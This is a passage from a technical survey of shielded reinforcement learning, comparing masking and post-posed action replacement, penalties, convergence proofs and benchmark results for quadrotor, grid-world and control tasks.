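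Markgraf and colleagues call this the flat-lining critic. When an action has several components, the critic is flat only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, so the policy can still improve along the edge. At a corner, where two or more limits apply at once, the policy can improve in fewer directions.

They illustrate the effect with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They train a critic on random actions, then let a deterministic policy follow the critic's gradient for 50 steps. Without a shield, the policy reaches the best action, which happens to be safe. With projection in the environment, the policy ends up proposing an action outside the safe set, and even projecting that action back onto the set does not give the best safe action.

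Another approach trains the critic only on executed actions and passes the gradient back through the projection to the policy. The critic then has a useful slope at 0.4, but changing the proposal from 0.7 to 0.69 still leaves the executed action at 0.4, so the derivative of the projection is zero and cancels that slope. This can be worse in practice than a flat critic, because a neural network critic is rarely perfect and its errors may leave some slope to follow, whereas the derivative of the projection is exactly zero every time. In the experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more damage with this approach than with the shield in the environment.

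The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as

```
penalty = w · (proposed action − executed action)²
```

With w = 1, a proposal of 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.09 and a proposal of 0.5 incurs 0.01. The critic's value estimate now rises towards the safe range, and once the policy is inside, the ordinary reward can guide it from 0.4 to 0.2. With a perfect critic, a constant penalty would lower the value of all unsafe proposals by the same amount, leaving the range between 0.4 and 1 flat. Krasowski and colleagues nevertheless found that a constant penalty improved training. One likely reason is that random exploration carries some proposals across the edge of the safe range, exposing the agent to the difference in reward.

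If the gradient passes through the projection, a penalty in the reward doesn't help, because the projection's zero gradient cancels it too. Programmers instead add the size of the correction directly to the policy's training loss. In an example from Markgraf and colleagues, the policy then moved to the edge of the safe set and stopped there. They propose training a second critic to predict future penalties from the proposed action, which works much like a penalty in the reward.

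Aliasing also hides what would happen without the shield. In *Distilling Safety Filters*, a team of robots trained with SAC and a shield collided in 98% of episodes once the shield was turned off.

The method in that paper never uses the critic to evaluate unsafe proposals. It uses implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for recorded actions, and then trains the policy to imitate the executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out well. This alone is not enough, because the shield kept the robots away from near-collisions and the records contain hardly any. The program therefore generates artificial near-collision states, computes the shield's action in each, and trains the policy to copy those actions, so no robot has to enter such a state. Policies that observed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes without the shield, while those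 that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

### How a penalty can spread to safe situations

A penalty for an unsafe proposal should make the agent avoid that action only where it is unsafe. But a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so the effect can spread to states where the action is safe. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens when an agent learns without a mask.

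Zabounidis and colleagues give the example of a corridor that ends at a staircase. The action "descend" works only at the staircase, and the agent starts at the other end. Each time the agent tries "descend" in the corridor, nothing happens and the learner lowers the action's logit. The network represents the staircase and the corridor similarly, so the logit falls at the staircase too. By the time the agent reaches the stairs, it almost never tries "descend", even though it needs that action there. They call this valid action suppression.

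Their theorem applies to a softmax policy that computes each logit as φ(s) · wₐ, where φ(s) is a list of features describing the state and wₐ holds the weights for action a. In a deep network, the features correspond to the last hidden layer. Let s* be a state that the agent has not visited yet and where a is valid. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for all n actions, then after T updates

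```
π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

K = sum over the T updates of  η · φ(s*) · average of [ c(s) φ(s) ]
```

Here η is the learning rate, and the average runs over the visited states. The factor c(s) is the probability of a in state s multiplied by how far a falls short of the policy's average result there. With 43 actions, the probability of a starts at 0.023 and is at most 0.00016 once K reaches 5.

The theorem has two conditions, which must hold until the agent first reaches s*:

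- *Dominance gap.* In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one.
- *Feature alignment.* The features of s* overlap with the weighted average of the features in the visited states, so that lowering the logit in those states also lowers it at s*.

Many implementations add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random. This limits how far the probability can fall but does not remove the suppression, and a large bonus slows learning in other ways. A mask prevents the problem because an action masked in the corridor receives no gradient there.

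Zabounidis and colleagues tested this with PPO in Craftax, a crafting and dungeon game with 43 actions, and in a MiniHack dungeon corridor with 11 actions. In Craftax, the unmasked agent's probability of choosing "descend" at a staircase dropped from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In MiniHack, the probability of opening a door when next to one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. For masked agents, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

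The unmasked agents recovered once they had visited enough staircases and doors. With the largest network, they ended with an average return of 43.9 in Craftax, compared with 45.6 for masked agents. In a simpler version of the game, they finished slightly ahead. Their main disadvantage was slower learning. In MiniHack, unmasked agents needed 84% of the training frames to reach a return of 1.0, while masked agents needed 63%.

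These results apply only partly to penalties under a shield. Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as invalid if it is impossible or unsafe, so the theorem covers unsafe actions in principle. But their experiments concern actions like "descend", which are impossible in most places, and include no shield that replaces such actions with useful ones.

Replacement can change the sign of the update. A policy gradient method lowers an action's logit when the action earns less than the policy's average, and being worse than the best action is not enough for that. The junction robot shows the difference:

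| Treatment of forward | Reward for proposing forward | Policy's average | Forward's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| random replacement | 2.5 | 2.35 | rises |
| random replacement, penalty of 2 | 0.5 | 1.35 | falls |
| always replace with right | 1 | 1.6 | falls |
| always replace with right, penalty of 2 | −1 | 0.6 | falls |

Forward is worse than left in all four rows, so each has the stated dominance gap. In the first row, the logit still rises and nothing is suppressed. The penalty causes the suppression under random replacement and strengthens it under a poor fixed replacement.

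The risk also depends on how often the action is safe. If the robot regularly passes junctions where forward is safe and useful, it gets direct evidence in favour of forward, and the theorem no longer applies, because it covers only the time before the first such visit. The risk is greatest for an action that the shield blocks almost everywhere but that the task eventually requires, such as a drone's command to land when the shield permits it only above a landing pad. By the time the drone first reaches the pad, months of penalties elsewhere may have taught it not to try landing. A Q-table would not have this problem, because it stores a separate value for each state.

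### Running a masked agent without its mask

Masking keeps training from suppressing rarely valid actions, but it gives the agent no reason to learn where those actions are valid. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from masked agents with the largest network, the agents' return fell from 45.6 to −0.9 in Craftax and from 1.0 to 0.3 in MiniHack. The logits of masked actions had never received a gradient in the states where the mask applied, so their values there were arbitrary.

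The network's features show the same gap. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the last hidden layer's activations in states where an action was valid and states where it was not. In masked agents, the two sets of activations had a correlation of about 0.8 to 1, which means the network barely distinguished the two kinds of state.

One solution, feasibility classification, adds an output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid. The agent still trains with the true mask, which also provides the labels for these predictions. After training, the predictions can replace the mask. The extra task lowered the correlation to about 0.4.

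The training loss weights each prediction by how much an error would change the policy. If the network wrongly rules out an action that the policy would never choose, nothing changes, but if it wrongly rules out "descend" at a staircase, the agent is stuck. In Craftax, agents using predicted masks reached a return of 43.2 with this weighting, compared with 21.2 with a standard loss that ignores the effect on the policy.

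The 43.2 is well below the 48.8 that the same agents achieved with the true mask, and roughly equal to the 43.9 of agents trained without a mask. So the method doesn't beat unmasked training in the final result here, but it avoids the long period of suppression and gives engineers explicit predictions they can inspect and correct.

A predicted mask cannot replace a shield. Zabounidis and colleagues report 99% accuracy, but if errors were spread evenly over Craftax's 43 actions, about a third of all steps would contain at least one. Most of these errors would affect actions the agent wasn't going to choose, and in a game the others usually waste a move. On a robot, one wrongly permitted action could cause the accident the shield was meant to prevent.

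## Whether learning converges, and to the same policy

A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a preemptive or post-posed shield, if the shield's rules stay fixed and the learner can see the shield's memory. With a table of values and unlimited training, learners then reach the same best return under both types of shield. With neural networks or limited training, the two types can still produce different policies.

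### Shield and environment as one process

Alshiekh and colleagues justify this with the product MDP, which combines the environment and the shield, so each state x is a pair (s, g) of an environment state and a shield state. A post-posed shield keeps every action available in x but changes what the unsafe ones do, whereas a preemptive shield removes the unsafe ones.

Krasowski and colleagues write out that change. Let T(x, a, x′) be the probability that action a leads from x to x′, and ρ(ã|x) the probability that the replacement rule picks ã. In the product MDP, their formulas become:

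```
a permitted:   T_post(x, a, x′) = T(x, a, x′)
               r_post(x, a)     = r(x, a)

a unsafe:      T_post(x, a, x′) = Σ ρ(ã|x) · T(x, ã, x′)
               r_post(x, a)     = Σ ρ(ã|x) · r(x, ã)
```

Both sums run over the permitted actions. At the junction, random replacement gives the forward action a reward of 2.5. The formulas use the same ρ for every unsafe action in a state, but they also cover projection if ρ can depend on the proposed action.

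The probabilities of the next state and reward now depend only on x and the proposed action, so this is an ordinary MDP, and existing convergence proofs apply if their requirements are met. For tabular Q-learning, the agent must keep trying every action in every state it can reach, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. A shield can make the first requirement easier to meet. As Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) note in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, some states can be reached only through unsafe actions, so a shielded agent never has to learn about them.

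### Why the best values agree

The two placements produce different MDPs, so convergence on both does not yet mean that the results match. To compare them, take any estimate V of the states' values and write the worth of executing a permitted action as

```
q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ T(x, a, x′) V(x′)
```

The optimal values solve the Bellman equation, which sets V(x) to the worth of the best available action. Under a preemptive shield, that is the largest q(x, a) among the permitted actions. Under a post-posed shield, assume the learner uses the naive tuple, which credits the proposed action with the reward received. The agent can then also propose an unsafe action, which is worth

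```
Σ ρ(ã|x) · q(x, ã)
```

This is an average over permitted actions, and an average never exceeds the largest of the numbers in it. Adding the unsafe proposals to the comparison therefore leaves the maximum unchanged. Both placements have the same Bellman equation:

```
V(x) = max q(x, a)     over permitted a
```

With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, this equation has exactly one bounded solution, so the optimal values agree in every state. At the junction, the value of forward is 1, 2.5 or 4, depending on the replacement rule, and never exceeds the value of left, which is 4.

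Hunt and colleagues prove the result for uniformly random replacement by translating policies between the original and shielded environments. Every safe policy behaves the same with and without the shield, and every policy under the shield corresponds to a safe policy in the original environment. Their theorem assumes only that the algorithm converges in the original environment. This assumption is slightly too weak, because the shielded environment is a different MDP and the algorithm has to converge there too.

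*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an algorithm that converges on all stationary, discounted MDPs with bounded rewards. "Safety filter" is a control engineering term for a component that overrides unsafe actions, much like a post-posed shield. The proof uses the same comparison of Bellman equations and extends it to continuous states and actions. It also covers learning that stops short of the optimum. If a policy's return is within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then the policy combined with the same filter has a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

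The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the winning region. The filter must also be deterministic and never change, and every training episode must start inside that region. Oh and colleagues say the standard exact method for computing a perfect filter does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, so their experiments use neural approximations.

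The convergence guarantees require a perfect shield because they are defined relative to the best safe policy. Suppose an overcautious shield forbids the robot from going left at the junction, although left is safe. Preemptive and post-posed shielding still agree with each other, but under either one the robot can earn at most 1, instead of the 4 it would get by going left.

### What a penalty does to the optimum

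Many designers subtract a penalty c from the reward when the agent proposes an unsafe action. In a table, this leaves the optimal values unchanged. An unsafe proposal is now worth

```
Σ ρ(ã|x) · q(x, ã) − c
```

which is strictly less than the best permitted action. The maximum stays the same, and so does the solution of the Bellman equation. This holds for any positive penalty, whether it is constant or grows with the size of the correction.

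When the shield always replaces forward with left, a penalty also breaks the tie between the two actions. The result does not cover a fixed punishment that replaces the reward, and such a punishment can still make forward look best.

A penalty for unsafe proposals lowers the return of every policy that makes them, but not the return of an optimal policy that makes none. That policy therefore stays optimal, even though the penalty changes the optimisation goal, as Markgraf and colleagues write. A table can always represent such a policy, but a network that outputs a distribution over actions may be unable to.

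Suppose a car can safely steer between −0.4 and 0.4, and its reward equals the steering value, so 0.4 is best. The policy chooses a centre m and proposes m − 0.1 or m + 0.1 with equal probability. The shield projects unsafe proposals to the edge of the safe range, and the penalty is 10 times the squared correction:

| Centre m | Executed steering | Average reward | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
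| 0.30 | 0.20 or 0.40 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 or 0.40 | 0.325 | 0.0125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The penalty moves the policy's best centre from 0.5 to 0.35 and lowers the car's reward for driving from the full 0.4 to 0.325. With a penalty factor of 1 instead of 10, the best centre would still be 0.5.

Even a table-based learner can miss the optimum in a limited training run. In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot shares the grid with a moving opponent. The Q-learning agent found the best path only when it submitted a ranked list of three actions at each step, rather than a single action, and was not punished for unsafe ones. Otherwise, it settled on a worse path. This result does not contradict the proof, which assumes endless training and exploration.

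### A replacement rule that changes during training

Alshiekh and colleagues require the replacement probabilities to stay constant over time, though the probabilities may depend on the environment state, the shield state and the agent's ranked list. If they change during training, T_post and r_post change too, and the product is no longer a single MDP.

Choosing the permitted action with the highest Q-value breaks this condition. If the robot's Q-table at first ranks right above left, a forward proposal earns 1. Once the robot has learned that left is better, the same proposal earns 4. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) covers such cases with a broader model, the modified-action MDP, in which the probability of executing an action may depend on the agent's whole policy.

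This rule does little harm to tabular Q-learning with the naive tuple. The shield replaces unsafe proposals only with permitted actions, so an unsafe proposal's average update target never exceeds that of the best permitted action, no matter how the rule shifts. The values of the permitted actions therefore still converge to the correct ones, provided the agent keeps trying all its actions.

Policy gradient methods are more sensitive. Suppose the shield handles a forward proposal by drawing again from the robot's own policy until it gets a safe action. The robot then acts as it would under a mask, but the average gradients differ:

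| | Left | Right | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive tuple | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| True gradient | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0 |

Raising the logit for left makes the robot propose left more often and makes the shield pick left more often as a replacement. The naive update omits the second effect. In general, this multiplies each state's contribution to the update by 1 − u, where u is the probability of an unsafe proposal in that state. With a single state, this only slows learning. In a network shared across many states, it gives too little weight to the states where unsafe proposals are most likely, so the combined update can point in a different direction from the true gradient.

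Hunt and colleagues warn that sampling a replacement action from the safe part of the agent's own policy may interfere with training, so they choose a safe action uniformly at random. A programmer who still wants to sample from the policy can compute the gradient from the executed action and its masked probability, as a masked agent would.

If the shield is being learned, the permitted set changes as well. Suppose a new shield permits only right at the junction. The robot proposes left 1,000 times, the shield overrides it each time, and the robot learns that proposing left is worth 1. The shield is then updated to permit left, which is safe. If the robot averages all its results, its estimate for left is still only 2.5 after another 1,000 proposals. Until that estimate approaches left's true value, the robot underrates every route that leads to the junction.

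Preemptive shields have a related problem. When the shield first allows left, a masked robot has never tried it, and the robot learned the values of the routes to the junction when only right was available. If the shield eventually stops changing, the convergence argument applies from then on, starting from the agent's current values. But the agent must still be exploring at that point, and its learning rate must not have shrunk too far, or it may never learn that left is better.

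### The learner has to see the shield state

The product MDP's states include the shield's state, so the learner needs to observe it. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that it does for both preemptive and post-posed shields, and their water tank example shows why this is necessary.

Suppose a learner with a post-posed shield sees only the water level and proposes "open" at 95 litres. If the valve has been closed for a while, the shield keeps it closed, and the level holds steady or drops by up to a litre. If the valve is already open, the shield allows the proposal, and the level holds steady or rises by up to 2 litres. The same observation and proposal therefore have different consequences, depending on what happened earlier.

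The problem is not Markov for this learner, so the usual convergence proofs do not apply. The learner can only learn an average over the two cases, and this average shifts with its policy, because the policy affects how often the tank reaches 95 litres with the valve open. The shield causes this difficulty, because without it the valve would always follow the proposal, and the level and the proposal would be enough to predict the next level.

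A preemptive shield's mask gives the agent part of the missing information. If the mask permits only "open" at 95 litres, the valve must have opened less than three seconds ago. But at 50 litres, the mask permits both actions whether the valve has long been open or long been closed, so the agent cannot tell from the mask which is true. Choosing "close" commits the agent to three seconds without inflow if the valve was open, and to nothing if it was already closed.

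A masked learner that sees only the level therefore has a non-Markov problem too, but a milder one. The environment always executes the action the learner chose, so the learner can still predict the next level from the current level and the action, but not which actions will be available afterwards. If a post-posed shield doesn't report its interventions, the learner can predict neither.

Adding the shield state gives the learner more states to handle. The tank's game has 602 states, about six for every litre of water, so a Q-table would need about six times as many rows. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the learner can do without the shield state if the current observation already determines it. In their grid worlds, the rule against crashing into walls needs no memory, but the rule against staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps needs a counter.

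Alshiekh and colleagues' remark that an agent with a post-posed shield need not know about it refers to policies that have finished training. The remark is true of safety, which depends only on the executed actions. For convergence, however, the learner needs the shield state unless its observations already determine it. The learner still need not know that a shield exists, because a programmer can add the shield state, such as the valve's timer, to its inputs like any other sensor reading.

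### Projection and the gradient

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that Q-learning with projection can miss the best safe action. Suppose the car's Q-function has a peak at a steering value of −0.2, a higher peak at 0.9, and a low value at 0.4, the edge of the safe range. The agent proposes 0.9 and the shield executes 0.4, although −0.2 would have been safe and better. Gros and colleagues recommend restricting both the choice of action and the update target to the safe set, as with a preemptive shield.

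The equal-optimum proof still holds because it concerns a different Q-function. The Q-function that Gros and colleagues use estimates the value of executing an action, and it needs to be accurate only inside the safe set. Under the naive tuple, the agent would learn the value of proposing 0.9, which is the low value of executing 0.4, so it would choose −0.2 instead.

For deterministic policies, Gros and colleagues derive a correction to the gradient:

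```
gradient = average of [ ∇π(x) · M(x) · slope of the critic at the executed action ]
```

Here ∇π(x) describes how the proposed action changes with the policy's parameters, and the matrix M(x) how the executed action changes with the proposed one. If the safe set has flat sides, M removes the part of the slope perpendicular to the active limits. For example, if two motors each have a thrust limit and only the first exceeds its limit, M removes the first motor's part and keeps the second's. An ordinary actor-critic method leaves M out, which generally biases its gradient.

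The correct gradient can be less useful than the uncorrected one. In the earlier example, where the car proposes 0.7 although 0.2 is best, M is zero, so the correct gradient is also zero. The critic's uncorrected slope at 0.4 would pull the proposal back towards the safe range. But in a network that serves many states, using the uncorrected slope also gives weight to changes that don't affect the executed action, possibly at the expense of changes that do.

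For stochastic policies, Gros and colleagues prove that the naive tuple gives an unbiased gradient, and their proof extends to shields that choose the correction by planning several steps ahead, provided the planner's objective does not depend on the policy's parameters. This condition is a gradient version of the requirement that the replacement rule stay fixed.

### Same optimum, different policies

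Even when the best return is the same, the first learning step can differ. These are the average gradients for the robot's original policy at the junction, with the naive tuple for the post-posed shields:

| Treatment of forward | Left | Right | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| preemptive mask | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0 |
| random replacement | 0.33 | −0.41 | 0.08 |
| always replace with right | 0.48 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
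| always replace with left | 0.18 | −0.63 | 0.45 |

In the last row, training pushes the robot most strongly towards proposing forward, because forward earns 4, the same as left, and the robot already proposes it more often. If training continues this way, the robot will stop proposing right and propose forward more often than left. It always goes left, as a fully trained masked robot would, but only because the shield corrects it. Without the shield, it would usually go forward.

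Hunt and colleagues argue that an agent has no reason to avoid unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them with the same safe one, and that random replacement will probably teach it to avoid them because the outcome varies more. The junction example suggests a different explanation, because a standard learner responds to the average reward, not its variance. The robot learns to avoid forward if the replacement is worse on average than the best permitted action. At the junction, this is true both of random replacement and of always replacing forward with right. If the replacement is as good as the best permitted action, the robot has no reason to avoid forward.

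Neural networks add further differences between the two placements. A table can store the correct value for every state and action, but a network has to trade accuracy in some states for accuracy in others, and that trade-off depends on its training data. The placements can produce different data because they can execute different actions during training. Policy gradient methods may also stop at a policy that no small change would improve, even if a better one exists.

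Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal values are the same whether the programmer builds projection into the environment or into the policy. They say this result is of limited practical use for continuous problems, where algorithms rarely find an optimal policy. They add that deterministic policies may reach different local optima under the two designs. Oh and colleagues do not settle how quickly an agent learns under a filter.

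## What experiments show during and after training

An experiment comparing preemptive and post-posed shields should give both the same set of permitted actions, train the same learner under each from the first step, and change nothing else. A 2023 benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues comes closest to this. It compares masking, which is preemptive, with two post-posed methods, random replacement and projection. Most other experiments compare one shield with no shield, or an agent that trained under a shield with one that received it later.

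### One safe set, three shields

The benchmark has two balancing tasks. In the first, a motor has to hold a pendulum upright. In the second, a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor's state has six variables, and its action has two components, thrust and tilt.

For each task, Krasowski and colleagues computed one set of safe states and used it for every shield. They trained agents using PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, DQN, SAC, and TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. They ran each combination with ten random seeds.

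All shielded agents stayed safe. On the pendulum, nearly all also ended with the same reward, so the quadrotor is the more informative task. The table gives the trained quadrotor agents' average reward over 30 test episodes, where values closer to zero are better. The percentages are intervention rates. These agents learned from the naive tuple, which credits the proposed action with the reward received.

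| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | about −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.15 |

Averaged over these four settings, random replacement scores −0.19, while projection and masking both score −0.25. With SAC, random replacement scores −0.15 and projection −0.20. Krasowski and colleagues rank the methods the same way based on the training curves of all five settings, and call replacement the best method for these tasks.

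However, each of the three methods comes first in at least one row of the table. The algorithm also mattered more than the shield in some cases, since the worst DQN agent did better than the best agent with continuous PPO.

The table has no intervention rates for masking because a masked agent never has an action replaced. Krasowski and colleagues report an "intervention rate" for masking, but it measures the size of the permitted set during an episode relative to its size at the hovering point. It can't be compared with the share of steps in which a post-posed shield changed the action.

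### Was masking at a disadvantage?

For continuous actions, the benchmark used the simple box mask described earlier, which excludes some safe actions when the set of safe actions is not a centred box. Krasowski and colleagues say this mask did well on the pendulum, which has only one action component, and had mixed results on the quadrotor.

The box may explain why masking came last with continuous PPO, but it does not explain the other results in the table. TD3 used the same box, and its masked agent scored higher than any other TD3 agent in the benchmark. With discrete actions, the shield checks each action separately and needs no box, yet masked agents did worse than agents with random replacement under both DQN and PPO.

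Krasowski and colleagues nevertheless describe discrete masking as easy to implement and say it performs well. It did perform well on the pendulum, where it matched the other methods. On the quadrotor, the masked DQN agent averaged −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a gap of 0.1 is weak evidence against masking.

Exploration could account for part of the gap. The DQN agents initially chose 13.7% of their actions at random, but this share fell to 0.4% within the first 10,000 of 200,000 training steps. After that, a masked agent almost always took the action it rated highest. Random replacement also swapped every unsafe proposal for a random safe action, so the agent kept trying alternatives as long as it proposed unsafe actions. If so, a masked agent with a higher exploration rate might have caught up, but the benchmark did not test this.

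Shielding did not always improve the reward. The unshielded discrete PPO agent scored −0.11, as high as the best shielded agent. But unshielded agents with continuous actions scored between −0.86 and −0.90, far below every shielded agent, and had violation rates of around 95%.

### Which learning tuple worked best

Krasowski and colleagues also compared the four learning tuples. Averaged over all five settings, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate, with both random replacement and projection. Its reward was also higher than the average of the unshielded agents during training.

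The averages hide a large difference between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. These are the quadrotor results for discrete PPO, which is on-policy, and TD3, which is off-policy:

| Learning tuple | PPO, random replacement | PPO, projection | TD3, random replacement | TD3, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| adaption penalty | −0.11 (0%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.22 (26%) |
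| safe action | −0.42 (82%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (28%) |
| both | −0.38 (32%) | −0.35 (16%) | −0.21 (6%) | −0.21 (28%) |

For TD3, the choice of tuple makes little difference. For PPO with random replacement, the safe-action tuple is by far the worst choice, and the shield still had to replace 82% of the agent's proposed actions after training. This result is expected given the biased gradient at the junction.

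With random replacement, almost all of the penalty's benefit came from continuous PPO, whose reward rose from −0.39 to −0.28. In the other four settings, the reward changed by about 0.02 or less. A designer who uses random replacement with an off-policy algorithm therefore has little reason to expect a penalty to help much.

With projection, the penalty reduced the intervention rate from 46% to 2% in discrete PPO, but only from 52% to 49% in SAC. Action aliasing is a likely cause of the difference, since the benchmark used the same penalty regardless of the size of the correction. In experiments two years later, Markgraf and colleagues paid particular attention to scaling the penalty.

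The tests of replacement rules are less conclusive. With the naive tuple, random replacement did better than the fallback controller in discrete PPO (−0.13 against −0.34), TD3 (−0.19 against −0.26) and SAC (−0.15 against −0.21), but worse in continuous PPO (−0.39 against −0.27). The differences were smaller with a penalty.

Krasowski and colleagues describe a fallback controller with a penalty as simple to implement and among the best methods they tried. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller. They also say the comparison needs to be repeated on more complex tasks, since both of theirs involve balancing a small system.

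### A grid world where penalties hurt

An older experiment seems to contradict the advice about penalties. Alshiekh and colleagues used Q-learning to train a robot in a grid of 15 by 9 cells, where it had to visit two coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or an opponent that circled the centre. The robot found the best path only when it submitted a ranked list of three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones.

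Several differences in design could explain the conflict:

- *What the penalty does.* The grid's punishment replaces the reward, and the executed action gets an update of its own. The benchmark's learner subtracts the penalty and makes only one update. The "both" tuple is closer to the grid's method, and it too did badly with PPO and random replacement.
- *How often the robot earns a reward.* The quadrotor receives one at every step. The robot in the grid receives one only after it has visited all the regions in order, so news of this reward has to spread backwards through the table one update at a time.
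- *How the learner stores values.* In a neural network, unlike a Q-table, a penalty can spread to other states, for better or worse.

The second difference may matter most. When the robot submits three actions and all are unsafe, it can update four entries in one step. Without penalties, all four updates reflect how promising the situation is, whereas with penalties, three reflect only that the action was unsafe. An agent that submits a single action makes at most two updates per step. This would explain why the robot needed both the list and the absence of penalties to find the path within its training time, although Alshiekh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

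Penalties did not cause this harm in the other grid, which has 9 by 9 cells, four bombs and a series of regions to visit. There, a shielded agent with a three-action list and penalties reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions did not.

Therefore, neither the grid result against penalties nor the quadrotor result in their favor shows how penalties affect learners in general. Alshiekh and colleagues also do not report how many times they repeated each run, whereas the later benchmark used ten seeds.

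The three remaining experiments also don't directly compare the two shield placements. In a driving task, a DQN agent steered a car around a block. The preemptive and post-posed shields each took two seconds to build, but the paper shows the learning curve of only one shielded agent. This agent learned faster than the unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end.

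In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations and left the score unchanged. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner, with both Q-learning and SARSA. SARSA is a related algorithm that updates from the action the agent actually takes next.

### Later comparisons

The 2023 benchmark is still a standard reference. In November 2025, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* cited it as evidence that action replacement performs best. Some newer experiments on parts of the same question favour masking.

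In 2024, Stolz and colleagues used PPO to compare their ray, generator and distributional masks with action replacement. In the navigation task Seeker, where an average of 70% of actions were permitted, all three masks did clearly better than replacement, which did better than PPO without a mask. On a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, the ray mask, the generator mask and replacement tied for the highest reward. The older box mask had come last on a similar task with continuous PPO, so better-shaped masks seem to remove at least that disadvantage.

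Stolz and colleagues conclude that masking works better than replacement as long as the permitted set isn't too small a part of the action space. That condition is hard to meet when actions have many components. Actions for their walking robot have six components and a limit on total power, and only about 8% of all possible actions stay within that limit. On this task, plain PPO scored slightly higher than PPO with the ray mask but almost always broke the limit. Training with replacement took 2.5 times as long as with plain PPO, about as long as with the ray mask and longer than with the generator mask.

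Two comparisons of masking and projection in driving gave mixed results. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking converged slightly faster, while Wang (2022) found that a masked agent reached its goal less often than one with projection. Wang's masked agent had only three actions to choose from, while the other had a continuous range, which may be why the masked agent did worse.

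Many recent demonstrations don't include a post-posed shield. In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two small grid worlds, one where the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava and one where it has to escape an adversary. They compared masks with several risk thresholds against unshielded PPO, averaging five runs for each. Their results show how a mask can let the agent concentrate on its task, but not whether a post-posed shield would have done the same. Their software supports both placements, so adding that comparison would take little extra work.

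Carr, Jansen and colleagues also compared masked agents with unshielded ones in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. The agents see only part of their surroundings, so the shield tracks every state the environment could be in, given what the agent has observed and done. It permits an action only if a safe strategy will still exist whichever of these states is the true one.

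The experiments cover six grid-based tasks in which rewards are rare. In one task with obstacles, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the goal after about 47 steps, so it starts to learn from the goal's reward much earlier than it would without the shield.

How much a shield helps depends on the task. In one task, where the agent has to evade moving robots, an agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. But the shield barely improved learning there, because the actions it blocked would rarely have led to a collision.

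### Adding a shield after training

An engineer can leave the shield out during training and add it when the agent goes into use. Brorholt and colleagues compared this with training under the shield on five control problems:

- *Random walk:* cross a finishing line in time, using slow, cheap moves or fast, expensive ones.
- *Bouncing ball:* keep a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible.
- *Cruise control:* follow another car closely without crashing into it.
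- *Voltage converter:* hold the output within half a volt of 15 volts, with little switching.
- *Oil pump:* keep the volume in a tank within its limits, and as low as possible.

Brorholt and colleagues built each shield from simulations started at sample points throughout the state space. This is much faster than an exact calculation, but it can miss a dangerous outcome, so the shields do not strictly guarantee safety. To test the shields, they ran agents that chose actions at random, since a trained agent might rarely propose unsafe actions. In a million runs with the bouncing ball, they saw no violation under the shield they went on to use.

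The researchers then trained agents with and without the shield, repeated each training ten times and evaluated every agent on 1,000 runs. The agents without a shield received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation during training. Higher penalties made these agents safer but never guaranteed safety. Those trained with low penalties had the lowest costs but broke the safety rules.

Overall, agents that had trained under the shield did better than agents that received it afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues also checked whether a better replacement rule would close the gap. These are the results for cruise control, where a lower cost is better:

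| Agent | Cost | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|
| trained under the shield | 6,912 | – |
| shielded later, random permitted action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| shielded later, rule trained for few interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| shielded later, rule trained for low cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| shielded later, permitted action with the highest Q-value | 11,493 | 14.6 |

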